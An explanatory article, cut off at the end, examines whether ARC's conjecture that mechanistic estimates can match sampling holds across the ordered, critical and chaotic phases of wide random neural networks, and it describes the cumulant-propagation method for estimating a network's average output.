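# Does a neural network's dynamical phase decide whether its behavior can be estimated faster than by sampling?

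## The claim, and what counts as beating sampling

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. People often want to know how a network behaves on average, such as how large its typical error is or on what fraction of inputs it does something harmful. The standard method is to run the network on a sample of inputs and average the results. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, think that a calculation on the weights can estimate these averages at least as accurately with the same amount of computing. They have shown this for wide networks of fixed depth with random weights, which is how networks usually start training. In some deep random networks, a small change to the input shrinks as it passes through the layers. In others, it grows until the new output bears no resemblance to the original, and there is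 a boundary between these two regimes. ARC's idea could work in one regime and fail in another.

### The average over inputs

The networks in question are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. An MLP of width $n$ and depth $L$ passes a list of $n$ numbers through $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each. Every neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to it. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A last round of weighted sums gives the output:

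$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)}\cdots\phi(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big)$$

Each $W$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of weights, and $\theta$ stands for all of them. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) poses ARC's problem for this network. Every weight is drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $2/n$, then held fixed. The problem is to estimate the network's mean output $\mathbb{E}_{X}[M_\theta(X)]$ for those weights when the $n$ input numbers are independent standard Gaussians.

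Most theory of random networks concerns a different average. Theorists usually fix one input, or a few, and ask how the output varies from one random network to the next. Physicists call an average over the weights annealed, and an average over inputs for one fixed network quenched. The two can differ. Flipping the sign of every weight in the last matrix flips the sign of the output, and both networks are equally likely, so the average over weights is zero for every input. A particular network's average over inputs is generally not zero. In ARC's problem the randomness of the weights matters only for scoring, when researchers average an estimator's squared error over many networks. Michael Winer, a physicist by training and one of the paper's joint first authors, comments on the forum LessWrong as Mikewins. There he calls the distinction "a powerful antimeme", meaning an idea that does not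 stick, and says he puts a slide about it into every talk.

### What sampling costs

Monte Carlo sampling draws $N$ random inputs, runs the network on each and averages the outputs. Its mean squared error is $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one network's output over random inputs, which we call the spread. One run takes on the order of $n^2$ multiplications per layer. If the spread is about 1 and the depth is fixed, reaching a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs and time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

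A network of width 256 with four hidden layers has five matrices of 65,536 weights, so a run takes about 330,000 multiplications. Estimating the mean output to within one percent of the output's standard deviation takes 10,000 runs, or 3.3 billion multiplications, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many runs.

Wu and colleagues divide each method's mean squared error by the variance of a single sample. Monte Carlo with $N$ samples then scores exactly $1/N$ on any network, so a method that scores 0.0001 is as accurate as 10,000 samples. It beats sampling if it takes less compute than running the network 10,000 times. The paper measures error against a mean estimated from about 17 billion samples.

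### Deducing an average from structure

*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 Alignment Research Center post by Eric Neyman and colleagues, gives a simple example of how one might beat sampling. Suppose a program checks an AI system's outputs for catastrophes and raises the alarm only when three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. Someone who has studied the system's internals can see that the conditions are independent and multiply their probabilities to get a $10^{-18}$ chance of catastrophe. Sampling the whole system would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs to find a single case, while measuring the conditions separately takes about three million by the post's count. That count is a little low, because a million runs produce one hit on average and quite often none. A usable estimate might take tens of millions of runs, which is still far fewer than $10^{18}$.

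Rare catastrophes are the reason for this line of work. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a failure too rare to show up in testing can become much more likely when the inputs change. Training on sampled inputs also doesn't address a failure that appears in none of the samples.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic when it follows deductively from the network's structure. Winer's later essay, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the working rule that a mechanistic estimate never assumes unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. He illustrates the rule with an arithmetic problem. Each whole number up to $2^{30}$, about a billion in all, scores $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and the problem is to find the average score.

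A sampler checks $m$ of the numbers and divides their total by $m$. The mechanistic alternative starts by presuming that the scores behave like independent coin flips, which makes the average roughly zero. It then checks $m$ numbers and divides their total by $2^{30}$, so that each checked number counts only for itself. It may pick the numbers at random, but it may not extrapolate from them. With $m = 1{,}000$, the sampler's typical error is about 0.03. If the presumption holds, the mechanistic estimate is off by about 0.00003, and nearly all of that accuracy comes from starting at zero. Winer grants that the estimate can be terrible if the presumption is false. ARC's position is that any such failure has a reason, and that an estimator given the reason would recover.

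### The matching sampling principle

ARC has turned that position into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every architecture, meaning a network design with its weights left open, there is an estimator $G$ with the following property. For every setting $\theta$ of the weights there is an explanation $\pi$, at most about as long as the list of weights, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

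- $G$ takes no more time than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network;
- its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the spread;
- it is mechanistic.

Stated like this the conjecture has a loophole, since $\pi$ could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it with a second input $c$, the context, which is random and which $\pi$ cannot anticipate. The accuracy requirement then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

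For random MLPs the weights themselves serve as the context, and the explanation can be empty. (It matters for trained networks, where ARC calls it advice.)

*Competing with sampling* acknowledges that sampling is hard to match, but an example shows why it might be possible. Suppose a logic circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, where simple reasoning suggests half. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. Over so many possible inputs, a gap that size cannot be luck, so some structure in the circuit must produce it, and $\pi$ can describe that structure. Perhaps several gates are correlated because they share inputs. Or perhaps only ten of the bits have any effect, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 settings. One can then check all 1,024 settings. If there is only time to check 512, one can count the rest as half ones and half zeros,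 which is slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC conjectures that sampling can be matched but does not promise to beat it everywhere. It expects the large gains on networks with a lot of structure.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", which is a weakness because the conjecture is trivial without that word. Monte Carlo already meets the time and accuracy requirements in expectation. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, calls the principle a "bold conjecture" and says that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most algorithms as mechanistic or not, but cannot yet write down a test for outsiders to apply. The vagueness matters less for random networks, because anyone can propose an algorithm that runs no samples, count its operations and check whether it beats sampling.

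### Three premises about deep networks

Under the post, a reader asked whether ARC's approximations would work only in architectures that avoid vanishing gradients. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change further back in the network. It is a product with one factor per layer, so in a deep network it tends to grow or shrink exponentially. Winer, writing as Mikewins, replied that the sum discussed in the post was for networks with one hidden layer, where the issue cannot arise. He then sketched what he expected for deeper ones. The sketch amounts to three premises, one for each regime that the formal theory calls chaotic, ordered and critical:

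1. Where gradients explode, the average output is a sum over exponentially many tiny, more or less independent regions of input space. It is therefore exponentially small, and answering zero beats sampling until the computing budget is itself exponential.
2. Where gradients vanish, the inputs to neurons in later layers concentrate around fixed values. One can replace each later nonlinearity with a straight line through the point of concentration and lose very little.
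3. At the critical setting in between, gradients still vanish, though more slowly, and they seem to do so "just fast enough".

The premise about exploding gradients rests on a short calculation. If the input space is split into $R$ equal regions whose outputs are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average over all of them has variance $\sigma^2/R$. Guessing zero takes no computation and has a variance-normalized error of about $1/R$, the same as Monte Carlo with $R$ samples. If $R$ grows exponentially with depth, so does the number of samples needed to match that guess. This argument requires the regions' outputs to cancel, which they don't always do. ReLU neurons never produce a negative value, so their own averages do not cancel.

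Linearizing is easy to justify when a neuron's input $z$ stays close to its mean $m$. The tangent line at $m$ is $\phi(m)+\phi'(m)(z-m)$, and its average is $\phi(m)$, so one can pass means from layer to layer without running any inputs. But sampling gets easier too, because if all inputs give nearly the same output, one run lands very near the average. For the premise to hold, the error of the linear approximation has to shrink faster than the spread does. The comparison is closer in the critical case, because concentration is slow and errors can build up over many layers.

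Winer prefaced these claims by saying that ARC does not fully understand every detail, and he described the critical case as "back-of-the-envelope". He also set aside a separate problem at high precision. Many of the series involved are asymptotic, meaning they get closer to the answer for a while but never converge. Wu and colleagues still list as an open question whether anyone can match sampling on random MLPs as the depth tends to infinity.

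### Three yardsticks

Whether "answering zero" succeeds or just avoids the problem depends on how error is measured. There are at least three ways to measure it, and the same estimate can be good by one and bad by another. The first two rows below use invented numbers. The lock example comes from *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a primer that Wilson Wu of ARC reviewed, where the "lazy estimator" guesses that the lock never opens. Here, one of the lock's 10,000 combinations is assumed to work.

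| Case | Estimate | Absolute error | Variance-normalized error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output nearly constant: mean 5, standard deviation 0.001 | 5.01 | 0.01 | 100 (worse than one run) | 0.2% |
| Output varies widely: mean 0.001, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 (worth a million runs) | 100% |
| Chance that a random combination opens the lock: 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | about 0.0001 (worth 10,000 tries) | 100% |

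Absolute error makes almost every estimation method look better than it is. An estimate of 5.01 for a true mean of 5 is poor if a single run of the network typically comes ten times closer. Dividing the error by the spread of the network's outputs corrects for this. The matching sampling principle uses this comparison, so it is the fair one for Winer's premises about average outputs.

For rare events, the same comparison becomes too lenient. If a failure has probability $p$, guessing zero has squared error $p^2$, while Monte Carlo with $N$ samples has expected squared error $p(1-p)/N$. The guess therefore has lower error once $p$ falls below about $1/N$, as Wu and colleagues observe about their own baseline. But guessing zero for every network doesn't show which networks are dangerous. Error relative to $p$ is a more useful measure here, and by that measure a guess of zero is always off by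 100 percent. Some scoring rules penalize it even more. Hilton describes language-model experiments scored with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite when the estimate is zero but $p$ is not.

Sampling does badly on relative error as well. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. At the lower end, plain Monte Carlo would need about $10^{11}$ runs to get within ten percent of the true probability. So an estimator can beat sampling on rare failures and still be of no practical use, because sampling itself does so badly on them.

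### Is plain Monte Carlo a fair opponent?

A commenter on ARC's post objected to the phrase "random sampling". ARC proposes to match simple Monte Carlo, and statisticians have better samplers. Importance sampling, for example, draws more inputs from the region where a rare event happens, then reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The commenter added that ARC's methods might help design such samplers.

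ARC replied that clever samplers gain their advantage by exploiting structure in the function, and that a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure. ARC also argued that the principle already covers these samplers. An unbiased sampler for a network's average is a program that receives the network and random coin flips and returns an estimate. ARC treats this program as a new architecture whose input is the coin flips. The program's average output is the network's average, and the variance of its output is the sampler's mean squared error. The principle with $\varepsilon = 1$ then implies that some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as the sampler in about the time the sampler takes to run once.

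ARC said only that this "almost follows". The principle allows a different estimator for each architecture, so a new sampler might require a new estimator, and no single estimator is guaranteed to work for every sampler. The argument also doesn't make the principle more likely to be true, but it does mean that one clever sampler that no mechanistic method could match would now count as a counterexample.

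The evidence so far differs between random and trained networks. On random MLPs of width 256, Wu and colleagues tried quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, well short of their own method, which tracks summary statistics of each layer. The ranking reversed on small trained language models, where Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling estimated rare outputs better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, although both did better than naive sampling. Hilton told his audience that ARC had not shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

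## Ordered, critical and chaotic networks

Winer's three regimes come from a theory of very wide random networks. The theory predicts how similar the signals from two inputs are at each layer of the same network. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) derived the equations in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) then worked out how many layers the similarity takes to settle.

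The theory covers MLPs with two adjustable settings, $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. Every weight is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_w^2/n$. Each neuron's bias, a constant added to its weighted sum, is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Below, "weight variance" means $\sigma_w^2$, not $\sigma_w^2/n$. ARC's random ReLU networks have a weight variance of 2 and no biases. This is He initialization, which Kaiming He's team recommended in 2015 because it keeps signals the same size from layer to layer.

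The equations describe averages over the weights, not ARC's average over inputs, but a short argument further down connects the two.

### The size of one signal

A neuron's pre-activation $z$ is its weighted sum plus its bias, before the nonlinearity $\phi$ acts on it. Suppose we know all the pre-activations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ at one layer for some input. Each pre-activation at the next layer is then a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance

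$$\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\Big(\phi(z_1)^2+\dots+\phi(z_n)^2\Big).$$

In a wide layer, the average over neurons is very close to its expected value. The signal size $q_\ell$, meaning the variance of the pre-activations at layer $\ell$, therefore follows a simple recursion, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian:

$$q_{\ell+1}=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_\ell}\,Z)^2\big]+\sigma_b^2 .$$

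For most activation functions one has to compute this expectation numerically. The error function, erf, is an exception. It is an S-shaped curve that runs from $-1$ to $1$, much like the more common tanh. Tirer, Bruna and Giryes (2020), in *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks*, give a closed form. For two Gaussian variables $u$ and $v$ that share a variance $q$ and have correlation $c$, it becomes

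$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{erf}(u)\,\mathrm{erf}(v)]=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2qc}{1+2q}.$$

*Neural-net-induced Gaussian process regression for function approximation and PDE solution* (2018) applies the same formula layer by layer and confirms it by numerical integration. Because the formula lets us follow a signal through an erf network with a pocket calculator, erf is a convenient running example.

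Setting $u=v$ turns the recursion into $q_{\ell+1}=\sigma_w^2\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2q_\ell}{1+2q_\ell}+\sigma_b^2$. At $q=1$ the factor multiplying $\sigma_w^2$ is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac23\approx0.4646$, so a signal of size 1 keeps that size whenever $0.4646\,\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2=1$. The pairs $(\sigma_w^2,\sigma_b^2)=(1.2,\,0.443)$, $(1.756,\,0.184)$ and $(2.0,\,0.071)$ all satisfy this condition. Each pair lies in a different phase, although a single signal has the same steady size in all three.

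Signals of other sizes quickly approach the steady value $q^*=1$. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* (2021) gives the slope of the erf recursion at $q^*$ as $4\sigma_w^2/\big(\pi(1+2q^*)\sqrt{1+4q^*}\big)$. For the middle pair of settings this slope is one third, so each layer removes about two thirds of any small deviation. A signal that starts at size 4 has sizes 1.41, 1.11, 1.04 and 1.01 over the next four layers. Poole and colleagues simulated tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer and found that sizes also often settled within four layers, while correlations between inputs took about twenty.

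### How similar two inputs remain

Two inputs to the same network meet the same weights and the same biases. Suppose both signals have reached size $q^*$, and let $c$ be the correlation between their pre-activations at some layer. Repeating the variance calculation for the covariance gives the correlation at the next layer:

$$C(c)=\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(v)]+\sigma_b^2}{q^*},$$

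where $u$ and $v$ have variance $q^*$ and correlation $c$. This function is the correlation map. The biases make the two signals more alike, because both receive the same constants. In a network with an S-shaped activation, the nonlinearity works the other way and pulls positively correlated signals apart. For the erf example the map is

$$C(c)=\sigma_w^2\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\Big(\frac{2c}{3}\Big)+\sigma_b^2 .$$

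Identical inputs stay identical, so $C(1)=1$ in every network. What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the map at that point, which Poole and colleagues call $\chi_1$ (chi-one):

$$\chi_1=C'(1)=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,Z)^2\big].$$

The squared distance between the two signals, per neuron, is $2q^*(1-c)$. If $1-c$ is small, the next layer multiplies it by $\chi_1$, so $\chi_1$ is also the average growth factor per layer of a small squared distance. In the erf example, $\chi_1=0.5694\,\sigma_w^2$, which gives 0.68, 1 and 1.14 for the three pairs of settings.

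In the ordered phase, $\chi_1$ is below 1 and small differences between inputs shrink. In the erf example with weight variance 1.2, large differences shrink too, and every pair of inputs ends up with correlation 1. In the chaotic phase, $\chi_1$ is above 1, small differences grow, and the correlation settles at another fixed point $c^*$ below 1. The critical line $\chi_1=1$ separates the two phases.

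In the chaotic example $c^*$ is about 0.54. The correlation between two inputs converges to this value, rising if they start unrelated and falling if they start nearly identical. The outputs stay partly correlated because both inputs share the same biases. An erf network without biases has $C(0)=0$, so unrelated inputs stay unrelated in its chaotic phase.

The chaos in this example is mild. A pair that starts with $1-c=10^{-6}$ reaches only about 0.0007 after 50 layers and needs roughly 100 to separate fully. How chaotic a network looks therefore depends on its depth as well as its phase, which is why Poole and colleagues use the term "transient chaos".

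### How fast the correlation settles

Close to a fixed point, each layer multiplies the remaining distance from it by the slope of the map there. The distance therefore decays like $e^{-\ell/\xi_c}$, where

$$\xi_c=-\frac{1}{\ln C'(c^*)}.$$

Schoenholz and colleagues call $\xi_c$ a depth scale. Once a network is several times deeper than $\xi_c$, the correlation between two outputs barely depends on how similar the inputs were. In the ordered example, $C'(1)=0.68$ and $\xi_c$ is 2.6 layers. In the chaotic example, the slope at $c^*$ is 0.91 and $\xi_c$ is 10.5 layers. At criticality, the slope is exactly 1 and $\xi_c$ is infinite.

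Machine-learning researchers care about this because it predicts which deep networks they can train. Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks on two standard image datasets and found that training worked when the depth was not much larger than $\xi_c$. In *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019), Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau trained 200-layer networks to recognize handwritten digits. Networks that started at criticality reached 93 to 98 percent accuracy with three different activations, while those that started in the ordered phase stayed at about 10 percent, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits.

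An infinite depth scale does not mean that correlations stay put. At criticality they still rise to 1, but more slowly than an exponential. Write $\varepsilon=1-c$. For a smooth activation, expanding the map around $c=1$ gives

$$\varepsilon_{\ell+1}\approx\varepsilon_\ell-\kappa\,\varepsilon_\ell^2,\qquad \kappa=\tfrac12\,C''(1).$$

Each layer then adds about $\kappa$ to $1/\varepsilon$, so after many layers $\varepsilon\approx1/(\kappa L)$. In the critical erf example, $\kappa=0.4$, so $\varepsilon\approx2.5/L$.

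For ReLU, Hayou and colleagues derived a different map:

$$C(c)=\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(c\arcsin c+\sqrt{1-c^2}\Big)+\frac{c}{2}.$$

Its slope is $1-\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two signals. The fraction $\theta/\pi$ is the share of neurons that are on for one input and off for the other. Because $\theta$ is about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, the loss per layer is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, which for small $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\varepsilon^2$. Each layer adds about 0.15 to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the result is

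$$1-c\approx\frac{9\pi^2}{2L^2}\approx\frac{44}{L^2}.$$

This formula describes only very deep networks. For two inputs that start out uncorrelated, iterating the map gives 0.13 after 10 layers, while the formula gives 0.44. After 50 layers, the map gives 0.012 and the formula gives 0.018.

The table follows two unrelated inputs through the three erf networks. It assumes that the first layer has no biases and produces signals of size 1. Each later layer applies the map once.

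| | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ | 1.2 | 1.756 | 2.0 |
| Bias variance $\sigma_b^2$ | 0.443 | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| $\chi_1$ | 0.68 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Final correlation $c^*$ | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| $1-c$ after 4 layers | 0.130 | 0.494 | 0.774 |
| $1-c$ after 10 layers | 0.012 | 0.255 | 0.613 |
| $1-c$ after 20 layers | 0.00025 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| $1-c$ after 50 layers | $3\times10^{-9}$ | 0.053 | 0.465 |

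Smooth activations have a line of critical settings, and $\kappa$ varies along it. For tanh at small signal sizes, $\kappa$ is about $2(q^*)^2$, because weak signals stay in the nearly straight part of the curve. A critical tanh network with $q^*=0.1$ therefore compresses differences roughly twenty times more slowly than the critical erf example. ReLU has only one critical setting with a steady signal, which is He initialization.

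### From pairs of inputs to one network

So far the theory says how two inputs compare, averaged over networks. To get from there to one network's average over inputs, take two independent random inputs $x$ and $x'$ and run both through the same network $M_\theta$. Because the inputs are independent, the average of the product of their outputs is the square of the network's average output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[M_\theta(x)\,M_\theta(x')\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(x)\big)^2 .$$

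Now average both sides over the weights. The left side becomes the covariance of two signals, which the correlation map predicts. Two independent Gaussian inputs of 256 numbers each have a correlation of around 0.06 in either direction, and wider inputs are closer still to uncorrelated, so the map starts from $c=0$. If $c_L$ is its value at the output of a network with $L$ hidden layers, then for each output neuron

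$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(\text{average over inputs})^2\big]=q\,c_L,\qquad \mathbb{E}_\theta[\text{spread}]=q\,(1-c_L).$$

The output's mean square is $q$. A fraction $c_L$ of it comes from the network's average output, and the rest comes from variation between inputs. The average is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the theory gives only its typical size, $\sqrt{q\,c_L}$. Finding its actual value for a given network requires examining the weights or running the network.

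With He initialization and ARC's standard Gaussian inputs, $q$ is 2 at every layer. The correlation starts at 0 and rises to 0.318, 0.494, 0.605 and 0.681 over four hidden layers. If $z$ is Gaussian with variance $q$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ has mean $\sqrt{q/2\pi}$ and mean square $q/2$, so the correlation after the first step is the squared mean divided by the mean square, which is $1/\pi$, or about 0.318. ReLU activations are never negative, so every neuron has a sizable average activation, and the next layer's weights combine these into a different average for each of its neurons.

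At the output of the four-layer network, the squared average is typically about 1.36 and the variance about 0.64, or about a third of their sum. This fits Wu and colleagues' observation that one run of such a network has a variance of order 1 when the depth is fixed. The variance is smaller in deeper networks. With 50 hidden layers it is about 0.024, so a single run lands close to the average.

By the same split, guessing zero every time has an expected squared error of $q\,c_L$. Dividing by the variance gives a normalized error of $c_L/(1-c_L)$. This is 2.1 for the four-layer ReLU network, about twice the error of running the network once. It is about 1.16 for a very deep version of the chaotic erf example, also worse than one run. Winer's premise about exploding gradients requires the average output to shrink with depth, but in this chaotic network the squared average settles at 54 percent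 of the mean square.

### Why gradient size does not define the phase

Winer described the regimes by what happens to gradients, and the theory partly supports this. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that the mean squared gradient is multiplied by $\chi_1$ with each layer back from the output. Over 50 layers, it changes by a factor of about $5\times10^{-9}$ in the ordered example and 665 in the chaotic one. So gradients vanish in ordered networks and explode in chaotic ones, provided the signal size is steady.

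At criticality the factor is 1, so in the limit of infinite width the mean squared gradient does not change. This conflicts with Winer's comment under Eric Neyman's post that gradients vanish even at criticality. The spread does shrink, because it depends mostly on large differences between inputs, while a gradient describes very small ones. In the critical erf example, 50 layers reduce $1-c$ from 0.001 to about 0.00098 for a nearly identical pair of inputs, and from 1 to 0.053 for a pair that starts out unrelated. Winer's argument can be restated in terms of the spread, which is what matters for sampling.

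ReLU networks without biases show more plainly that gradient size is the wrong test. If $a$ is positive, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(az)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Multiplying every weight by $a$ therefore multiplies the whole output by a constant:

$$M_{a\theta}(x)=a^{L+1}M_\theta(x).$$

If all the weights in a He-initialized network with 50 hidden layers are increased by 10 percent, the weight variance goes from 2 to 2.42, and the output and its gradients become about 129 times larger. Reducing the weights by 10 percent instead makes the gradients about 215 times smaller. By gradient size, the first network is exploding and the second is vanishing.

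Yet neither change affects the correlation between any two inputs or how an estimator compares with sampling. Suppose someone has a good estimator for the original network. To use it on a rescaled one, they divide the weights by $a$, run the estimator and multiply the answer by $a^{51}$. The squared error and the variance both grow by a factor of $a^{102}$, so the variance-normalized error stays the same. Monte Carlo also needs the same number of samples. An argument that estimators beat sampling wherever gradients explode can't be right, because it would apply to the enlarged network but not to the original, even though the comparison with sampling is the same for both.

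The two descriptions of $\chi_1$ come apart here. If signals change size from one layer to the next, the slope of the correlation map at $c=1$ is

$$\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'^2]\;\frac{q_\ell}{q_{\ell+1}} .$$

When the signal size is steady, the last factor is 1 and the slope equals the factor by which small squared differences grow per layer. In the enlarged ReLU network, squared differences and the squared signal both grow by a factor of 1.21 per layer, so the slope is still 1. If the slope defines the phase, every ReLU network without biases is critical, whatever its weight variance.

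Some authors use the labels differently. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, call a ReLU network chaotic when its weight variance is above 2, because its signals then grow without limit. They restrict their general results about the chaotic phase to tanh.

When a ReLU network has biases and a weight variance below 2, the signal settles at $q^*=\sigma_b^2/(1-\sigma_w^2/2)$ and the slope is $\sigma_w^2/2$, so the network is truly ordered. With a weight variance above 2, the signal soon outgrows the biases, and the map approaches the one for networks without biases. The correlation does not settle below 1 in either case, so although a wide, fully connected ReLU network of this kind can have exploding gradients, it cannot be chaotic in the sense that matters for averages over inputs.

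### Networks of finite width

The equations above are exact only in the limit of infinite width. In a finite network, an average over $n$ neurons deviates from its expected value by a relative amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and these deviations build up over many layers. In *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (November 2026), Caesar works out how these deviations affect the critical line.

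Caesar treats the logarithm of the squared distance between two nearby inputs as a random walk, with one random step per layer. The average step is

$$\ln\chi_1+\frac{a_1}{n},$$

where $a_1$ is a number that depends on the activation and the settings. It is negative for the tanh networks in the paper, and a small example from the paper shows why. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean over many networks stays the same. But a typical network has about as many factors of 0.9 as of 1.1, and since $1.1\times0.9=0.99$, it loses 1 percent every two layers. A few networks with an unusual run of 1.1s hold up the mean.

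To keep the distance steady in a typical network, $\chi_1$ must therefore be slightly above 1. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, the critical weight variance rises by about $8/n$. Caesar tested this by simulating two inputs layer by layer at widths from 16 to 1,024. The formula matched the simulations within statistical error from width 256 upward. At width 64 the measured shift was 0.14, compared with the predicted 0.12. For the critical erf example, the same formula gives a shift of about $7.5/n$, which would raise the critical weight variance at width 64 from 1.756 to roughly 1.87.

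Researchers had disagreed about whether such a shift exists. Calculations of averages over many networks found none at this order, while simulations of individual networks found the transition at larger weights. According to Caesar, the two methods measured different quantities. The average over networks depends heavily on the rare networks in which distances grow, and its critical point moves slightly toward smaller weights.

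This matters for scoring an estimator because the matching sampling principle compares its average squared error over networks with the average spread over networks. A few unusual networks can strongly affect both averages when the depth is comparable to the width. Caesar's simulations of tanh networks at the infinite-width critical line, with inputs that start at a correlation of 0.5, are consistent with this. The mean of $1-c$ falls faster than the infinite-width theory predicts, and its typical value falls faster still.

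The effect is small at the sizes Wu and colleagues tested. For ReLU with He initialization, each layer multiplies the typical squared signal by about $e^{-2.5/n}$, so it shrinks by about 4 percent over four layers of width $n = 256$.

Networks deeper than they are wide behave differently. Caesar considers a tanh network of width 64 exactly on the infinite-width critical line, with a bias variance of 0.05. Over 100 layers, the typical squared distance between two nearby inputs shrinks by a factor of 14. Gradients follow the same random walk. The median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is 8 percent of its value at the output, compared with 83 percent on the corrected line. So gradients do vanish in a typical finite-width network at the nominal critical setting, as Winer said, and a width-64 network placed there is ordered.

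## Estimating an average by cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of one particular network by starting from the distribution of the inputs, which they know exactly, and working out how each layer changes it. ARC calls this cumulant propagation, and its researchers introduced the basic idea in 2022 in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the details that make the method accurate came later, after the team set out to outperform sampling.

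### Summarizing a layer

For fixed weights and a random input, the $n$ pre-activations at any layer are random numbers whose joint distribution is far too complicated to write down for a deep network. Cumulants summarize this distribution. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three neurons is the average product of their deviations from their means. The fourth-order cumulant of four neurons is the average product of their deviations minus what a Gaussian with the same covariances would give. Every cumulant beyond the second order is zero for a Gaussian, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

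In a wide random network, the higher-order cumulants are small because each pre-activation is a sum of $n$ activations with random weights, and such sums are close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. For polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that the mean square of a cumulant of order $r$ is usually at most of order $n^{1-r}$. So a typical covariance between two neurons is about $1/\sqrt n$, and a typical third-order cumulant is about $1/n$. The algorithm tracks the cumulants up to some order $K$ and treats nearly all the others as zero.

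Choosing $K$ involves a tradeoff between accuracy and computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants.

Other researchers had already worked out the cases up to $K=2$. Frey and Hinton gave formulas in 1999 for the mean and variance of a ReLU neuron with Gaussian input. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) added an exact series for the covariance of two neurons. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) followed means and covariances through networks that classify handwritten digits, and found that classification in these networks depends largely on how the layers transform the means and covariances. Wu and colleagues extended the method to any $K$, analyzed its error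 on wide random networks and compared it with sampling.

### Through the weights and the nonlinearity

The algorithm starts with standard Gaussian inputs, which have mean zero, variance one and all other cumulants zero. It then alternates between two steps.

The linear step is exact. If a layer's activations have mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the next pre-activations have mean $W\mu$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. Cumulants of order $r$ transform in the same way, with $r$ copies of $W$. This takes about $n^{r+1}$ operations, so the highest order tracked accounts for most of the computation.

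The activation step is harder, because a nonlinearity mixes cumulants of different orders. Consider first a single neuron whose pre-activation is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For ReLU, its mean activation is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,g(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $g$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the area under it to the left of $x$. For two jointly Gaussian neurons, Wright and colleagues derive

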